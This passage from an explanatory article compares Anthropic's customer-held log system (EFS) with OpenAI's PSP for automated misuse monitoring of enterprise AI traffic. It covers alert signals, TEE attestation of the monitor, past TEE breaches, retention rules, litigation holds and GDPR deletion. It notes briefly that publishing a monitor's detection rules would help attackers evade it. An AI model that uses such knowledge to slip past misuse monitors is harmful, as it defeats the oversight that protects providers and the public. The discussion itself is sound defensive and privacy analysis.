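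Signals from many customers could also help OpenAI trace a thief who uses several companies' stolen keys, which is difficult with separate EFS logs. OpenAI might learn even more from the index, because it includes requests that a classifier selected for storage but that never led to an alert. OpenAI mentions coordination "across accounts" in its announcement but doesn't specify whether PSP compares different customers' accounts.

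### What the signal reveals

A signal of this kind contains too little information to reveal the terms of a takeover or a patient's name. If OpenAI used ten categories and three levels of severity, there would be 30 possible signals, and each would contain less than five bits of information. A single letter in an ordinary text file takes eight bits.

It can still reveal something about the customer in context. A serious biological alert from a drug company that has never worked on viruses might suggest a new research programme. A burst of cyber alerts from a bank might mean the bank is testing its defences or has been hacked, and it may want to tell its regulator before a supplier finds out. The index also shows when the system stored records and how many.

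Large banks may object more to the loss of control. Under PSP, OpenAI could suspend a service over an alert that the bank's own staff would have cleared in five minutes. EFS avoids that risk, but people outside the bank then depend on the bank to respond to alerts. That is probably a reasonable trade for a well-run bank, but when Anthropic knows little about a company, a signal to the provider seems worth the small loss of confidentiality.

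### How protected hardware could verify the monitor

Customers of both companies have to trust that only software reads their logs. Gogia told CBINEWS that the security industry has worked with derived signals for a generation, so the hard part of such a system is verifying it. Special hardware could provide evidence for some of what customers now have to take on trust.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a computer that keeps its contents hidden from the people who run the machine. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, explains how AI companies use TEEs to process prompts. Applied to the insurer's log, the same method would work like this:

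1. The provider publishes the monitor's source code and a fingerprint of the finished program.
2. It starts the monitor inside a TEE.
3. The hardware signs a certificate, called an attestation, that contains the fingerprint of the program actually running.
4. The insurer's key service checks the signature and compares the two fingerprints. It allows decryption only if they match.
5. The monitor reads the log inside the TEE and sends out only its alerts.

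An ordinary access policy might not detect an employee who took over the monitor's role, but that employee would have no valid attestation and could not decrypt anything.

Publishing the whole monitor would help attackers avoid it. The provider could instead keep the detection rules secret and publish only the surrounding program that controls what leaves the TEE. The insurer could then confirm that only a category and severity reached OpenAI, without learning what triggers an alert.

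Updates are a harder problem, because every new version has a new fingerprint. If the insurer had to approve each one, improvements would be delayed. If it accepted any version that the provider had entered in a public log, it might discover a bad one only after the program had read its data. Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* lists updates, appeals and incidents among the open problems of using this hardware for safety checks. Tetali leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, so the company is interested in the method, but the talk explores the subject and does not describe PSP.

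Recent failures show how much the security of TEEs depends on the software around the hardware. Miller describes a breach at Phala, a company that runs AI models only in TEEs. The affected server was in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At another provider, NEAR AI, the hardware worked but the program inside it had a flaw, and an attacker ran malicious code there in November. Outside reviewers had noticed in August that the control routes had no password, but they missed the two other flaws that the attacker needed. Four volunteer reviews of a third service, Venice, including Miller's own, missed a weakness that could have let an insider read the model's answers.

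Neither company is known to run its misuse monitor in a TEE, and OpenAI's announcement and data terms for PSP don't mention protected hardware. OpenAI does use TEEs in a separate product, Private Inference, which protects prompts while the model processes them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI introduced it on 29 September and announced a pilot with a few customers on 25 November. It is still in alpha, an early test stage, and has no public price, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026). OpenAI sells PSP and Private Inference as the two halves of a package called Private Intelligence.

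Anthropic has published a white paper on running models this way. *OpenPcc* (2026), a research paper on an open system for the same purpose, describes the white paper as a high-level overview without an implementation others could deploy. Even a working version would not by itself protect EFS logs, because the monitor reads them after the model has finished.

For now, the insurer could run a cheaper test by planting a fake password in its log and watching for anyone who tries to use it. Miller recounts how the security researcher HD Moore ran a similar test on AI providers by putting fake secrets into prompts. Afterward, OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, disconnected three of those providers. An attempt to use the insurer's fake password would show that someone had obtained the text, but not who. The test would also miss an employee who read the log and did nothing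 with it.

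## Whether the 30-day requirement still applies

Bloomberg reported the launch of EFS on 23 November in an article whose web address contains the words "zero data retention policy". Kommersant's summary, which links to the article, adds that customers must still store their data for 30 days. Both can be true if customers, rather than Anthropic, now keep the data for the required period.

That explanation fits most of the evidence, but customers on transitional ZDR are exempt from the 30-day requirement for now, and Anthropic's general terms don't settle how long an EFS customer has to keep its own log.

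### Three meanings of zero retention

Convective calls zero data retention "one name for several separate promises". A buyer could take it to mean that Anthropic keeps no copy, that no copy exists anywhere, or that nobody at Anthropic can read a copy. The table shows which of these are true for a customer that buys Claude directly from Anthropic. The EFS column is for a customer that has turned on both its own storage and fully automated review.

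| | Default 30-day rule | Transitional ZDR | EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps no copy | False | True, with exceptions | True after the transfer, with exceptions |
| No copy exists | False | True, unless the customer makes one or an exception applies | False |
| Nobody at Anthropic can read a copy | False for flagged conversations | True, unless an exception applies | Anthropic promises this, but the exceptions may apply |

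The exceptions are data the law requires Anthropic to keep, conversations its safety systems flagged, and features that ZDR doesn't cover, such as file uploads.

Under EFS a copy has to exist, because the monitor works by reading a log. Under Legacy ZDR, saving employees' prompts in the company's own systems was optional, though many companies probably did it.

Amazon Bedrock shows why a buyer should ask about every company that handles its prompts. Even under the June rule, Anthropic kept no copy of Bedrock customers' prompts, and its employees could not read them. But Amazon had a copy, and according to AWS's *Data retention*, customers had to choose a setting that let Amazon's staff review it.

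Anthropic called that arrangement 30-day retention. Its usage best fits a definition of "zero retention" in which the company running the service, whether Anthropic or a cloud provider, does not store the data. If the term meant only that Anthropic stores nothing, Bedrock customers would have had zero retention all along. EFS meets the stricter definition once the log has reached the customer's bucket.

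### Is 30 days a minimum under EFS?

Press reports have consistently said that the data must be kept. In August, an unnamed source told Reuters that the 30-day requirement would stay but customers could use their own cloud. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns* attributes the same plan to Bloomberg. After the launch, Kommersant and Europa Press gave the 30-day figure, again from Bloomberg.

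The evidence comes from Reuters and Bloomberg. Bloomberg's November report is the strongest because it describes the finished system, while the Reuters report described a plan that Anthropic could have changed.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* page supports the idea that EFS changes who keeps the data. By default, Anthropic keeps prompts and responses for at least 30 days and rules out ZDR wherever a customer has access to a Covered Model. The page then introduces EFS for organisations that find "Anthropic-held data retention difficult", and describes what they would store as "retained monitoring data". EFS is meant to solve the problem of Anthropic holding the data, so the data is still kept.

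*API and data retention* is more ambiguous. It states that Covered Models require 30-day retention, that Legacy ZDR is therefore unavailable, and that eligible organisations can use the models under EFS ZDR. This could mean that EFS is a way to meet the 30-day requirement or an exemption from it. The first reading is more likely, because Anthropic sends EFS data to the customer's storage, and an exempt customer would not need to store anything.

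None of this specifies how many days of logs a customer must keep. The "rolling window" in Anthropic's September announcement implies some minimum, but if the window covered only seven days, a seven-day log would be enough.

The Stack attributed the phrase "under their own retention policies" to Anthropic's September post, but it seems to be a loose paraphrase. In the post, Anthropic offers customers their own "encryption keys, access policies, and audit logging" and doesn't mention retention policies. The phrase would be strong evidence against a fixed minimum if Anthropic had used it, though even a customer that writes its own policy might have to choose a period of at least 30 days.

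Claude Enterprise, the business version of the chat application, already works like that. An organisation can choose how long to keep its chats, and Anthropic states next to the instruction that the minimum is 30 days. OpenAI also states that customers using its rival system must not delete records before 30 days. Anthropic states no such minimum for the customer's copy in *Covered Models*, *API and data retention* or the September announcement. This is only weak evidence that no minimum exists, since it would normally appear in a setup guide or a contract.

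Thirty days is certainly the default retention period for data that Anthropic holds. EFS customers probably must also keep their logs that long, but this is based on Bloomberg's reporting, not on Anthropic's general terms. A customer that plans to delete its log after a week should get written permission first.

The 30-day figure can also be a minimum or a maximum. Anthropic promises to keep data for "at least" 30 days, while AWS keeps it for "up to" 30 days. An EFS customer can presumably keep its own log for longer, and some may have to. US securities rules require brokers to keep many business communications for at least three years. If the content of a conversation with Claude makes it one of these communications, a broker can't delete it after 30 days, even if Anthropic would allow it.

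### Transitional ZDR

The 30-day requirement does not currently apply to some customers. Under transitional ZDR, an eligible company can use Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 without anyone having to store its prompts. Anthropic or the company's cloud provider contacts those that qualify, and others can apply.

The permission covers a company's "own internal business applications", so the insurer's claims analysts could use Fable 5.2 to summarise medical reports. A chatbot that answers policyholders' questions would probably not qualify, because its users are outside the company. The insurer would have to run the chatbot under the default rule, move it to EFS, or use a model that isn't a Covered Model.

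Anthropic describes the arrangement as temporary but gives no end date on the *Covered Models* page. In a post introducing Fable 5.1, AWS gives the last day as 31 December 2026 on both Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS. For a Bedrock customer without its own bucket, a prompt sent to Fable 5.1 on 31 December would not be stored, but Amazon could keep one sent on 1 January until 31 January.

Before EFS was ready, Anthropic accepted weaker monitoring of these customers to keep their business. It evidently judged the risk tolerable for a few months and for companies it had selected. This shows that Anthropic is willing to waive the 30-day rule when it trusts a customer enough, though it doesn't contradict the company's argument for stored logs.

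Moving from transitional ZDR to EFS increases how much data is stored. If the insurer mainly wants no record to exist, transitional ZDR suits it better than EFS, even though ZDR is temporary and EFS is permanent.

The transition is different for a customer moving from the default rule. Suppose the insurer has let Anthropic store its data and its EFS setup takes effect on 10 December. Anthropic applies EFS only from that date, so its copy of a prompt from 9 December would ordinarily expire on 8 January. For the first month, the insurer's new records could be in its own bucket while its old ones are still on Anthropic's servers.

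### Which rule applies to whom

The table gives the rules as of early December 2026. Only partners that Anthropic has approved can use Mythos 5.2 under any of them.

| Arrangement | How long the data lasts | Who stores it | Does it cover Mythos 5.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard commercial use of a Covered Model through the API | At least 30 days; up to 30 on Bedrock | Anthropic, or Amazon or Google where they run the service | Yes |
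| Claude Enterprise chat | Indefinitely, or a period of at least 30 days that the customer chooses | Anthropic | Only if Anthropic has approved the customer |
| Transitional ZDR | No storage after processing | Nobody, apart from the exceptions | No |
| EFS with customer storage | 30 days, according to Bloomberg | The customer | Yes |
| Consumer plans | Anthropic's existing consumer terms | Anthropic | No |
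| Models that are not Covered Models | The customer's existing agreement, which may include ZDR | Depends on that agreement | Not applicable |

Anthropic's announcement offered ZDR only on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, although CX Today reported in its September headline that Anthropic had dropped the retention requirement for both Mythos and Fable 5.1. Anthropic later added Fable 5.2, but the *Covered Models* page still doesn't list the temporary permission for any Mythos model. The partners with access to the Mythos models, which are the least restricted, therefore stayed under the 30-day rule unless Anthropic made an individual exception.

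EFS changes that. *API and data retention* lists Mythos 5.2, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 among the models that eligible organisations can use under EFS ZDR. Kommersant also describes the change as covering Mythos. The *Covered Models* page mentions only Fable when it introduces EFS, but Anthropic wrote that passage before the launch, and it still describes EFS as upcoming. A company that wants Mythos 5.2 with its own storage needs separate approvals for the model and for EFS.

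The June rule didn't change how Anthropic stores consumer and Claude Enterprise chats. An organisation using Claude Enterprise keeps its chats indefinitely unless it changes the default setting, so 30 days was never the maximum for those users.

One company can be under several retention rules at once. On Anthropic's own platform, a customer divides its work into workspaces, each with its own retention setting. The insurer could keep Legacy ZDR in a workspace that uses only older models, accept 30-day retention in a second, and use EFS in a third. Whether data from a particular request is stored would then depend on the workspace and model used.

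On Bedrock, a customer chooses a retention mode for its account or for one project, and does so separately for each geographic region. Allowing retention in Virginia, for example, doesn't automatically allow it in Frankfurt. A customer can also forbid every mode except zero retention across its whole organisation, in which case Bedrock blocks Fable 5 instead of storing the data.

When Anthropic has approved a Bedrock account for ZDR on a model, that model's list of allowed modes includes "none". The bank can check this with one request, which is better evidence than an email from a sales representative. AWS wrote these instructions before the EFS beta, so they don't show how a customer-owned bucket appears in the list.

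### The dispute over the name

Anthropic has a reasonable case for calling EFS zero data retention (ZDR). Its older definition of ZDR covers only what Anthropic stores, and Convective also defines the term as a vendor's commitment. ZDR never prevented customers from keeping their own records. On this view, a bank that saves its prompts in its own account is not retaining data with Anthropic.

The definition also matches what many large customers wanted. They objected to trusting one more company with their data, and EFS means they don't have to. One company that serves legal teams, quoted in the September announcement, welcomed access to the models "without the model provider retaining their data" and did not complain about having to retain the data itself.

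Privacy rules also don't generally forbid keeping a copy of the data, and who can access a record often matters more to a hospital than whether the record exists. Anthropic tells organisations that handle patients' records to use its HIPAA-ready service instead of ZDR. That service can store data if encryption, access controls and audit logs protect it.

Critics reply that the data is still retained if the customer must keep a copy. The Business Index joked in *Anthropic Reverses Data Policy As Customers Push Back Before IPO* (2026) that "the data's still there — just moved rooms". MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents, argues in its post *Anthropic's Zero Data Retention* that EFS isn't true zero retention and that a name based on custody would fit better. It also points out that Anthropic still reads the data.

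Two companies that praised EFS in Anthropic's September announcement described it as retention, as the critics do. Stripe looked forward to "retaining conversation logs" in its AWS environment, and FIS to "keeping retained data in our own account".

The critics are right that the name can mislead, and the people most likely to be misled are those who never see the contract. Suppose the insurer offers policyholders a symptom checker that uses an older Claude model under Legacy ZDR. The insurer keeps no logs and tells users that nobody stores their questions. It then moves the service to Fable 5.2 under EFS. Its supplier still provides "zero data retention", so the insurer's staff may leave the privacy notice unchanged, but the notice is now false because the insurer stores the logs itself.

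Anthropic made this mistake easier to make in September, when it announced that EFS combines "the privacy of zero data retention" with misuse detection. That is nearly true of privacy from Anthropic's employees, but not of privacy from the customer's own administrators, a thief who breaks into the storage bucket, or an opposing party in a lawsuit.

Careful readers can at least tell the arrangements apart by the newer labels, Legacy ZDR and EFS ZDR. But "legacy" suggests an old version of the same promise, and the promise has changed. "Customer-held retention" would probably sell less well, but it would be a clearer name.

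### Theft

In the earlier examples, the insurer runs a million Claude sessions a month, so its EFS log would hold about a million sessions at any time. An intruder who could watch the insurer's traffic for one hour would see about 1,400 sessions on average, while one who could read and decrypt the bucket for the same hour might copy all million.

If the log contains personal data from the European Union, the insurer must normally notify its regulator within 72 hours of discovering the theft. It may also have to notify the people affected, which would require identifying them from a month of free text. They may not all be Claude users, since a prompt such as "summarise this report" might include someone else's medical history.

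EFS spreads this risk out compared with the default rule, under which a thief who stole Anthropic's stored data could get many companies' records at once. Breaking into one customer's bucket exposes only that company's records. The advantage is smaller if Anthropic runs the monitor for many customers, because an attacker who took over the monitoring system could use its permissions to open their logs. Each customer could stop this by revoking access, but only after noticing the attack.

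### Court orders

A court can override a company's promise to delete data, as happened in a lawsuit against OpenAI. The New York Times and other publishers had sued the company for using their articles to train its models, and they argued that it was deleting ChatGPT answers that might contain evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

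The order covered conversations that users had deleted and API data that OpenAI normally erased after 30 days. Most of the people affected were not involved in the lawsuit. OpenAI had to save new logs for more than four months, until 26 September, and the logs it had already saved remained available for the case. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

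The order did not affect OpenAI's customers with zero data retention, because the company had no logs of theirs to preserve. It also exempted ChatGPT's enterprise and education plans.

If a company is under the default 30-day rule, a similar order against Anthropic could keep the company's prompts to Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's servers for months because of a dispute the company had no part in. Under EFS, Anthropic would have little or nothing to preserve after the transfer, so the customer would keep most of the protection that OpenAI's ZDR customers had.

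The protection may not be complete. In US lawsuits, a company must produce records in its "possession, custody, or control", and some courts hold that a company controls records it has the practical ability to obtain. A plaintiff could argue that Anthropic has this ability because its monitor can read the customer's log. Anthropic could answer that its terms allow only automated safety checks and that the customer can withdraw access at any time. The 2025 order didn't settle this, because it concerned logs on OpenAI's own systems.

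EFS gives less protection when the customer itself is in court. Suppose a policyholder sues the insurer for rejecting a claim and asks for everything the claims analyst typed into Claude about it. Under Legacy ZDR, the insurer could truthfully reply that it had no record, unless it had made one itself. Under EFS, it has the past month's prompts and answers, and the policyholder's lawyers can demand them.

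The insurer must also stop deleting relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. In federal court, a judge can impose penalties if a party loses electronic evidence that it should have saved. If the policyholder's lawyer sends a letter threatening to sue on day 20, the insurer can't let its automatic rule erase the analyst's prompts on day 30. It must either find and preserve those records or suspend deletion for the whole log.

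The log might also help the insurer by showing that the analyst asked Claude only for a summary and made the decision alone. Some of the material, such as confidential work by the insurer's lawyers, would be exempt from disclosure. But the insurer would have to review the records to decide which to withhold, and it would pay for that review even if it won.

### Deletion requests

European data protection law lets people ask a company what personal data it holds about them and, in some cases, have it erased. A policyholder could send the insurer such a request about an EFS log. Under Legacy ZDR, the insurer would have had to search only its ordinary files.

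Finding the policyholder's data may be the hardest part. The name could appear in a prompt, an attached report or Claude's answer, or the analyst might have used only a claim number. Searching the log means giving an employee or a program broad access to records that the insurer has tried to restrict.

The insurer usually has one month to respond, about as long as the log is kept, so a record made on the day of the request would be deleted automatically around the deadline. But the insurer can't wait for that, because the law requires erasure "without undue delay" when the person has a right to it.

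Whether the policyholder has that right depends on why the insurer keeps the log. A company may refuse if it still needs the data for a lawful purpose, and detecting stolen credentials is a plausible one. It may also keep data that EU or national law requires it to keep, or that it needs for a legal claim. A supplier's contract doesn't count as a requirement of EU or national law. Even if Anthropic requires 30 days, the insurer can't rely on that requirement alone and still has to justify keeping the policyholder's medical details on security grounds.

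Erasing one person's records could also leave gaps that the monitor can't distinguish from an attempt to hide misuse. Anthropic could prevent this by letting customers record an approved deletion without keeping the deleted text. *API and data retention* doesn't describe such a procedure, so a company with European customers should ask about it before turning on the log.
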